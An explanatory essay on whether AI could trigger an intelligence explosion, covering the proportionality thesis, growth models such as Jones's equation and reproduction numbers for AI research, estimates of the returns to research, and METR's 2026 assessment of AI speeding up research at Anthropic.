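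Yudkowsky's best evidence came from human evolution. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzees' and have a similar basic design, yet no number of chimpanzees could have built a city. Bostrom likewise credited human dominance to a slightly expanded set of mental abilities. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, reports an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The evolutionary evidence also partly supports Hanson, because people with brains like ours lived as foragers for most of the past 100,000 years, and the later growth came from knowledge they accumulated together. Yudkowsky took up the dispute again in 2013 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which presents the returns on reinvesting intelligence as an open problem.

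A better reply to Hanson is that an AI doesn't have to work as one mind. Training a person takes decades, but a developer can copy a trained AI onto as many chips as it can get. Suppose the laboratory's AI is 10 per cent less productive than a researcher, and there are enough chips for 100,000 copies. If the work divides well, the copies do as much as 90,000 researchers. If each copy were instead 10 per cent more productive than a researcher, the total would be 110,000. So passing the human level would matter much less than the number of copies. Bostrom adds that copies could share what they learn by swapping data, which people can't do.

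In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers similarly argued that even if human thinking were already close to the best possible, growth in speed and numbers alone might produce something very near AI++. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did over five years in the Manhattan Project.

Running more copies of a model can't entirely make up for limited ability, because the copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Bostrom doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce a masterpiece equal to Proust's. If some step in AI research needs an idea that no copy can have, more copies won't help, and progress will depend on the ability of the best researcher.

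### Whether the gains shrink

Even an AI that outperformed the whole research community might find each improvement smaller than the last. Chalmers considered a series of machines in which the first gain in intelligence is 10 per cent, the second 5 per cent and the third 2.5 per cent. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives several reasons to expect the gains to shrink. One is that researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a regular pace from 1971 to 2014, but each doubling took 18 times as much research effort by the end as at the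 start. Thorstad argues that using AIs as researchers would not remove this difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

A single bottleneck can also limit a process. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be reduced, speeding up the rest can never make the program more than ten times as fast. Experiments, factories and power supplies could limit AI research in the same way.

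Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, but the other three results don't have this problem.

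Chalmers briefly supported the proportionality thesis by suggesting that Alan Turing's advantage in design ability over an average human was relatively small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Turing's machines may not have been able to design machines themselves, and the thesis requires growth in that ability.

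A simulation study shows how a gain in intelligence could bring a smaller gain in research speed. In the model used by Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability $\beta$, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction $r$ of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

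$\beta + (1 - \beta)r$

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. An agent with a $\beta$ of 0.10 then picks a productive one 19 per cent of the time, and an agent with a $\beta$ of 0.11 does so 19.9 per cent of the time. The second agent is 10 per cent more intelligent but less than 5 per cent faster. In this model the speed-up can never exceed the ratio of the two agents' intelligence. But Luuk's agents only choose among hypotheses already on a list, so the model leaves out the possibility that a more intelligent agent would think of new ones.

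Bostrom expected recalcitrance to stay low or fall around the human level. In one version of his model, recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises, so that intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He based this on the assumption that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad points out that the effort had grown enormously. Bostrom also suggested that a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the whole internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a system would not already have read most of it on the way to the human level. Language models did learn from vast amounts of online text long before they could do research.

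Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. He grants that harder problems may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Progress can also accelerate while ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows fast enough. His evidence is therefore a good reason to reject a proportionality thesis that holds always and without limit, but it doesn't rule out a long period of rapid improvement that starts near the human level.

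### Excellent at AI research, poor at other things

Good assumed that a more intelligent machine would be a better designer of machines. Among humans, the more intelligent person is not always the better designer. Thorstad observes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. Chalmers had anticipated this objection and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires some ability G such that systems with more of G can create systems with proportionately more of it. G might be programming skill. It must also be correlated with abilities that people care about, such as doing science or making weapons.

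An ability can be used to improve itself without growing explosively. At one of Chalmers's talks, a teacher in the audience parodied Good's argument by imagining a "superteacher" who surpasses all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher would train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers answered that someone who teaches 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the limits of the human brain would probably make the gains shrink. AI developers can change the learning system itself as well as its training, so they have a better chance of avoiding those limits, but they still have to show that gains in one system carry over to the next.

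Once the argument is about G, the first system could be well below the human level in most respects. It might be poor at law, conversation and moving around a room, and still be good enough at AI research to design a better AI researcher. Chalmers notes that G need not bring other abilities directly if it brings the ability to create systems that have them, so a narrow researcher could eventually build a general one. In an extreme example, evolution created intelligence without having any, though it took hundreds of millions of years.

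In July 2026 OpenAI demonstrated part of such a process. Given a loosely worded instruction, its model GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves. Sol chose the settings, allocated the chips, started the runs and monitored the results without human help. The demonstration shows that a system can take over a substantial part of AI research without matching people at everything else. It doesn't show that Sol could design a successor better than itself, because this was skilled work on an existing kind of model, and Luna was smaller than Sol.

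### A threshold of self-reference

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) instead puts the threshold at a capacity for self-reference. It starts from von Neumann's theory of machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build others at least as complex as themselves. His design for a self-reproducing machine contained a full description of the machine. One component copied the description, another followed it to assemble a new machine, and a controller attached the copy to the new machine so that it could repeat the process.

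Zhang and colleagues conjecture that an AI needs something similar to keep improving without human help. They call it introspection, an AI's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that a program can simulate its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and write a modified version.

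The system needs an adequate description of everything about itself that it might change, and a way to read that description and act on it. For a language model working alone, the description would have to cover its billions of adjustable numbers and the machinery that runs them. Zhang and colleagues find only part of this ability in current models, which can predict their own behaviour and judge whether they know an answer, but not reliably.

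They prove that complete self-modification requires such a description, but only for a finite, self-contained program in a formal model. The proof doesn't guarantee that the modifications would be improvements. They also cite experiments in which language models criticised and revised their own answers and stopped improving after a few rounds. But those models had little or no outside feedback, whereas AI research depends on experiments that can show that an idea is wrong.

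A system that designs a separate successor also doesn't seem to need a complete description of itself. Chalmers had already rejected a similar claim by a critic, pointing out that artificial evolution and machine learning can produce intelligence without complete self-knowledge. Human researchers build AI systems without a blueprint of their own brains, and Sol could train Luna without a blueprint of itself. The proposed threshold may well apply to an isolated program that rewrites itself, but there is little reason to think it applies to thousands of AI researchers building and testing new models. In any case, the threshold isn't a level of intelligence, since a one-line program can print its own code.

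### The premise that remains open

Good's argument, with Chalmers's addition, establishes that any lead over the existing designers is enough to start an explosion if each gain in designers' ability to do AI research improves the best system they can build by at least the same proportion. The explosion would continue until something outside the process stopped it. The lead has to be over the whole research community and its tools, but many copies of a system could provide it even if each were less able than a good human researcher.

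Whether gains carry over from one generation to the next in this way is an empirical question that reasoning about the definition of intelligence can't settle. In 2012 Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and wrote that the prospects for a full singularity might largely depend on it. He was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

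## The threshold as a strength of feedback, not a level of intelligence

Whether gains carry over from one AI system to the next depends on how much further improvement each improvement brings. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces this idea with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The number of neutrons grows exponentially if $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and falls towards zero if $k$ is below 1.

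Adding bricks raised $k$, because a neutron then had more chances to hit a uranium atom before it escaped. Fermi had calculated that $k$ would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, though there was nothing special about the bricks in the 57th. The team held the reaction down with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and then pulled one rod out a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new steady value. After the last pull, with $k$ at 1.0006, it kept rising and doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

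Feedback can have a large effect even when $k$ is below 1. When $k$ is 0.9, one extra neutron leads to a total of 10, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. When $k$ is 0.99, the total is 100. AI could similarly multiply the effect of human research many times without starting a runaway process.

The speed of the reaction depended on the time between generations. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, as fission products decayed. Without these delayed neutrons, $k$ would have been 0.9946, so the reaction couldn't grow faster than they allowed. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given a $k$ of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

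Yudkowsky offered the pile as a simple starting point, not an argument by analogy. Uranium bricks don't push a cadmium rod back out, for example, whereas an AI might find a way round whatever was slowing it down. He then described three possibilities for AI. With the equivalent of $k$ well below 1, engineers could build AIs as able as von Neumann, one of the cleverest people who ever lived, without causing an explosion. Millions of these AIs would achieve only slightly more than one, and life would go on much as before. With $k$ slightly above 1, AI would gradually speed up the growth of the whole economy. With $k$ far above 1 and a short time between generations, a single system could improve itself very quickly.

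### Deriving the growth condition

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make AI twice as efficient to run. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers because the easiest ideas have been used up, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress continues but slows down.

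If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and any number of them fits within eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

The economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation makes this precise:

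$dA/dt = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$

For AI research, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how well people can work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a given month. If it is 0.6, they make only about one and a half times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

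$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$

With a $\beta$ of 0.4 and a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls by 24 per cent every time efficiency doubles.

Next, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to efficiency, so $L = cA$, where $c$ depends on the number of chips. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

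$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, the growth rate rises as $A$ rises, and the model reaches a finite-time singularity. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If $\lambda$ is smaller, growth slows. The number of chips affects how fast this happens but not which of the three outcomes occurs.

Two examples show how much depends on which exponent is larger. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

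| | $\lambda$ = 0.6, $\beta$ = 0.4 | $\lambda$ = 0.4, $\beta$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 87% | 115% |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 35 months | 121 months |
| All later doublings included | 46 months | no limit |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. The slowing process also gets there, but takes ten years instead of three.

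Both Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and Forethought's analysis summarise the two exponents by their ratio, $r = \lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research, which is 1.5 in the first example and 0.67 in the second. Another summary is the total exponent on $A$ once AI does the research, $1 + \lambda - \beta$, which is 1.2 in the first example and 0.8 in the second. Both summaries pass 1 when $\lambda = \beta$, but their values are not interchangeable.

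The speed also doesn't depend on $r$ alone. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is two-thirds, $r$ is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the one before, rather than 87 per cent. Forethought's projections leave out the losses from working in parallel, so they correspond to this faster case.

The condition doesn't include the AI's level of intelligence, but the step $L = cA$ holds only if AI can do every part of the research. If some part still needs people, adding more copies of the AI will not increase $L$ in proportion. In this version of the argument, the AI must therefore at least be able to replace AI researchers, but it doesn't also have to be more intelligent than people.

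### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate $r$ while people still do most of the research, by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. The best data come from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Its developers test proposed changes and estimate how many Elo points each update gains. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests to measure research effort. This gave an $r$ of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold of 1 but too close to rule out a higher value.

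In four other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which it compared with the number of people publishing relevant papers.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | What became more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.8 | Computing time for a given strength of play |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan within given limits | 1.1 | Computing time |
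| Image recognition | 1.4 | Compute for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of practice needed |
| Satisfiability, which checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 | Computing time |

All four estimates below chess in the table are above 1, but each is based on a single data point and none is statistically distinguishable from 1. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI puts $r$ for the whole US economy at about 0.25, close to an earlier estimate of 0.32. So software probably has unusually high returns to research, though its $r$ may not be above 1.

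The measurements also don't quite match the model, in which a gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more researchers. The image-recognition figure measures the computation needed to train a system rather than to run it, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much practice a system needs.

Counting papers or authors is a poor way to measure research effort. The transformer, the design behind most language models, uses connections between layers that researchers developed for image recognition, so a count of language papers misses some of the work that went into it. Counting only the staff and chips of leading AI companies misses academic research. If academic effort has grown more slowly than the companies' effort, leaving it out makes total effort appear to grow faster than it did, and the estimate of $r$ comes out too low. Other errors could make the estimate too high.

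The equation may fail when research effort grows very quickly. Economists developed it for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. It puts no limit on how much work can happen at once, which implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time to run.

Forethought started from these estimates and adjusted them for AI. Several kinds of software improvement multiply one another's benefits, such as a better training method and better instructions and tools for the finished model. New abilities matter as well as lower costs. Each of these considerations might double $r$, and together they led Forethought to a best guess between 1 and 4. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made past progress with more and more compute for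 experiments, which they would not have with a fixed supply of chips.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, put the chance that software improvements alone would accelerate at about 50 per cent. They cite a related estimate of 1.2 for $r$, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The agreement between these analyses is weaker support than it appears, because they share authors and most of their measurements. The adjustments are also as large as the differences they are meant to settle. A reasonable conclusion is that $r$ for AI software is around 1, and that the existing data can't show whether it is above or below 1.

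### Fifteen per cent for each point

In 2026 people and AI systems still did AI research together, so research effort did not rise in proportion to AI's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by following one improvement round the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and progress accelerates on its own if their product is greater than 1:

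$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$

The first term is the returns to research, as before. The second, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability. The third, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They based the third term on the relationship between training compute and a model's ECI score, in which ten times as much compute adds about 15 points and 1 per cent more adds about 0.065. They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. If capability is the exponential of the ECI score, so that each extra point multiplies capability by the same factor, the elasticity is 6.5.

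With these numbers, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Gaining one ECI point through software takes roughly a 15 per cent improvement in algorithms. That improvement makes further progress harder, and with an $r$ of 1, keeping up the same growth rate takes 15 per cent more research effort. If the more capable AI adds more than that to the research effort, growth speeds up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than 15 per cent more productive.

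The estimate of the actual figure comes from a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. In a survey for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives

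$\ln 4 / 16 \approx 0.087$

or about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people's own impressions. It also refers to engineers' productivity, and research depends on compute as well as labour. Both problems suggest that the true figure is below 9 per cent.

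An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Suppose AI made engineers twice as productive over the first 12 points and doubled their productivity again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but it would be about 6 per cent over the first 12 points and 17 per cent over the last four, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

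The threshold is no more certain. Estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold a year, depending on the method and on which improvements they include. With tenfold growth in the same formula, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. If research effort were growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent. There is some reason to expect faster growth in effort, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

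The missing elasticity can also be estimated from spending. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more copies of a model implies that one ECI point is worth as much as running about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. How much this adds to total research effort depends on how much the copies contribute to it, which Cunningham and colleagues measure by the copies' share of research spending. If running AI researchers took up a tenth of the research budget, one more point would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Even if a point were worth 30 per cent more copies, the share would have to be about half to reach the threshold. No company has published its share.

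So the conclusion that AI progress had not become self-sustaining by September 2026 is plausible but weakly supported. The more useful result is that the condition depends on how much one more ECI point helps research, rather than directly on the model's score. A model with an ECI of 150 could meet the condition while one with 170 failed it, if an extra point helped research a great deal at 150 but hardly at all at 170. The score still matters indirectly, because an extra point tends to help more when the model is already more capable.

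A single score can also hide which abilities are improving. The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at AI research, not at medicine, law or running a company. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow for a narrow acceleration, in which algorithms improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in the wider economy does not. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, because computers can easily check whether a new algorithm runs faster. Even within AI research, the gains may be confined to some tasks. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, improving it can at most double its speed, however good AI becomes. Progress would then speed up for a while and stall until AI could help with something else.

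### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

$\mathcal{R} = \chi a / \sigma$

The recursive gain, $a$, is how much an increase in AI's research capability could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system is $\chi$. The hardening rate, $\sigma$, is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, but its effect fades if $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1.

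Suppose $a$ is 3 and $\sigma$ is 2. If half of each gain carries over to the next system, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.75. If the laboratory then finds a faster way to check its AI's ideas, so that 80 per cent carries over, $\mathcal{R}$ rises to 1.2 and passes the threshold, although the AI is no more intelligent than before. If the laboratory ran out of easy problems or required slower safety reviews, $\mathcal{R}$ could fall below the threshold again.

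Burtsev's simulations show how much outcomes can differ even when the starting level of capability is the same. They vary only the recursive gain, keeping the same research budget and half-year delay before an improvement speeds up further research.

| Recursive gain ($a$) | $\mathcal{R}$ at the start | Years to broadly competent AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
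| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a gain of 0.5, $\mathcal{R}$ never reaches the threshold of 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, $\mathcal{R}$ rises slightly above 1 for a time, as a larger share of each improvement gets through, then falls back below 1 because progress has become harder, all before AI becomes broadly competent. With a gain of 15, the step from broad competence to superintelligence takes about five months.

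Burtsev chose the values of $a$ to produce different kinds of behaviour and set the 24-year baseline to match surveys in which experts gave dates around 2050, so these dates are not forecasts. The model assumes a ceiling on what any one approach to AI can achieve, which is why $\mathcal{R}$ always falls eventually. A major new idea could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration.

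Passing the threshold may not be visible at first, because just above it each round adds only slightly more than the last. At the initial pace of research in Burtsev's baseline, a reproduction number of 1.1 would make a small lead double only about every 87 years, which would not stand out on a graph of benchmark scores. The acceleration becomes easier to see as $\mathcal{R}$ rises or research gets faster, though the time each round takes still limits it.

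Progress can also be fast below the threshold. If a company doubles its research budget, it makes discoveries twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. In Burtsev's model the two effects cancel and $\mathcal{R}$ stays the same. This matches the derivation from Jones's equation, where more chips make research faster without changing whether $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. A steep rise in capability therefore isn't enough to show that AI has started to sustain its own improvement. Showing that requires measuring how much each improvement contributes to the next.

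### Several laboratories together

A group of laboratories can pass the threshold even if none of them does so alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7. Each improvement at one also leads to an improvement 0.4 times as large at the other, through published papers, shared software or people changing jobs. If both start with an improvement of size 1, each gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's in the next round, for a total of 1.1, and then 1.21 in the round after that. Without sharing, the improvements would shrink to 0.7 and then 0.49.

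Burtsev compares an open group like this with secretive laboratories whose research feeds back mainly into their own work. Although the open group spends 20 per cent less effort on research and every member starts below the threshold, it goes from broadly competent AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the secretive laboratories. The figures depend on how much sharing Burtsev assumed, but the arithmetic holds for any group whose members help one another enough.

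Hanson may therefore be right that no single project is likely to outpace all the others combined, but the field as a whole could still have a runaway process. A test of one company's AI could also miss the threshold, because much of the feedback would pass through its competitors.

### Feedback through money and chips

The conditions so far leave out new chips, unless outsiders supply them. But more capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips, and the chips can train and run better AI. Including this loop counts growth in compute as part of the process instead of an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues do so with a general result from a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek on feedback between different kinds of research and the economy. Under their assumptions, AI progress accelerates if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1:

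1. The research loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms.
2. The training loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more training compute and data.
3. The experiment loop, in which the money pays for compute to test ideas and run AI researchers.

At the estimated 9 per cent per ECI point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the other two loops would have to supply the remaining 0.44. If compute makes up half of the research effort and extra data makes no difference, each additional ECI point would have to increase spending on compute by about 4.5 per cent. An AI could therefore meet the combined condition while being well short of the 15 per cent threshold for research alone.

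Nobody has measured this response well. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but some of that growth would have happened without better models, as more people took up existing ones. Investors also fund much of the companies' spending based on what they expect AI to earn later. The effect on the economy as a whole still looks small. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

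AI could also improve chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate $r$ at about 4 for research on chip technology, compared with about 1 for software. They started from 5 for all the inputs to chip research and reduced it to 3 because human thinking is only part of those inputs. They doubled this to 6 because better chips allow more capable models as well as more copies, then lowered it to 4 because progress is getting harder. For chip production, they argue that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, which gives an $r$ of at least 1 before counting any improvement in the robots.

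They put the chance of acceleration at about 65 per cent for chip technology alone and 80 per cent for chip production alone. They put it at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and about 90 per cent for all three. These estimates are rough personal judgements and leave out regulation and other human decisions that could slow the process. They also apply only once AI can do the work, which for chip production includes physical work.

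The wider loops are slower than the software loop, but they require less of any one AI. In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, the training loop could even be strong enough by itself. An AI that was worth paying for but useless at AI research would meet the condition if each additional ECI point increased spending on training compute by more than about 15 per cent.

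## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

All these conditions depend on how much a better model speeds up development of the next one, and nobody has measured that directly. The ideal experiment would take two laboratories with the same staff, chips and unsolved problems, give one a new model while the other kept the old one, and compare their progress after six months. No company is likely to run this experiment. Comparing a company with its own past is a poor substitute, because over a year it also hires people, buys chips and learns from competitors.

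The available measurements don't directly show how much AI speeds up AI research. A laboratory can write far more lines of code without making more discoveries, and engineers' estimates of their own productivity can be badly wrong. A steeper rise in benchmark scores shows faster progress but doesn't identify the cause. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures sped up at around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at writing a program and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI also found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. New training methods and more compute per answer could explain the faster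 progress even if AI had done none of the research.

### Trials, surveys and merged code

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) highlights the best-known randomised trial, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The tools dated from early 2025 and the slowdown no longer applies, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust later surveys.

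By February 2026, the trial design could no longer measure the speedup reliably. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment, many developers didn't want to work without AI and held back tasks where they expected it to help most, so the remaining tasks understated its benefit. The new data suggested that AI was now speeding developers up, but didn't show by how much.

Surveys can also be used to estimate how much AI speeds up research, but their results can be unreliable. In Anthropic's survey about Claude Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its supporting software. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's engineers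 also reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, questioned what exactly the engineers had been asked and how long they spent answering. Self-reports collected by METR showed a gain of about twofold, and also came with a warning not to rely on them.

Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in merged code, the code that engineers add to the company's shared software. METR's staff disagree about what this implies for research. If engineers spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and every program needs a fixed amount of both, then cutting coding time to zero would only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI sped up the other work too, or that engineers now do less of it for each line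 of code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses this kind of model to infer a gain in research productivity from the code figure, but presents the inference as a personal opinion.

A less impressive explanation is that people chose to program different things once writing code took less effort. They could test many more ideas, including ones that would not have justified a week of an engineer's time, and still find only about as many good ones as before. Code output would then rise much faster than useful results.

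### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models free of charge. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the evaluators could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

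METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are ones that a computer program or a language model can grade. The public part of the evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
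|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores under other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The main AECI figure corresponds to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The benchmarks are becoming too easy for the newest models, which makes differences between those models harder to measure.

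Including unreleased models changes the shape of the curve considerably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic had attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, refitted the AECI scores without the smaller Sonnet models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the data quite well. On that reading, a human discovery produced part of the gain, and the later acceleration was less than twofold.

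METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and that other factors probably influenced the change of pace in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the original. This attribution is much less certain than the change of pace itself, because nobody could observe Anthropic over the same year without its models.

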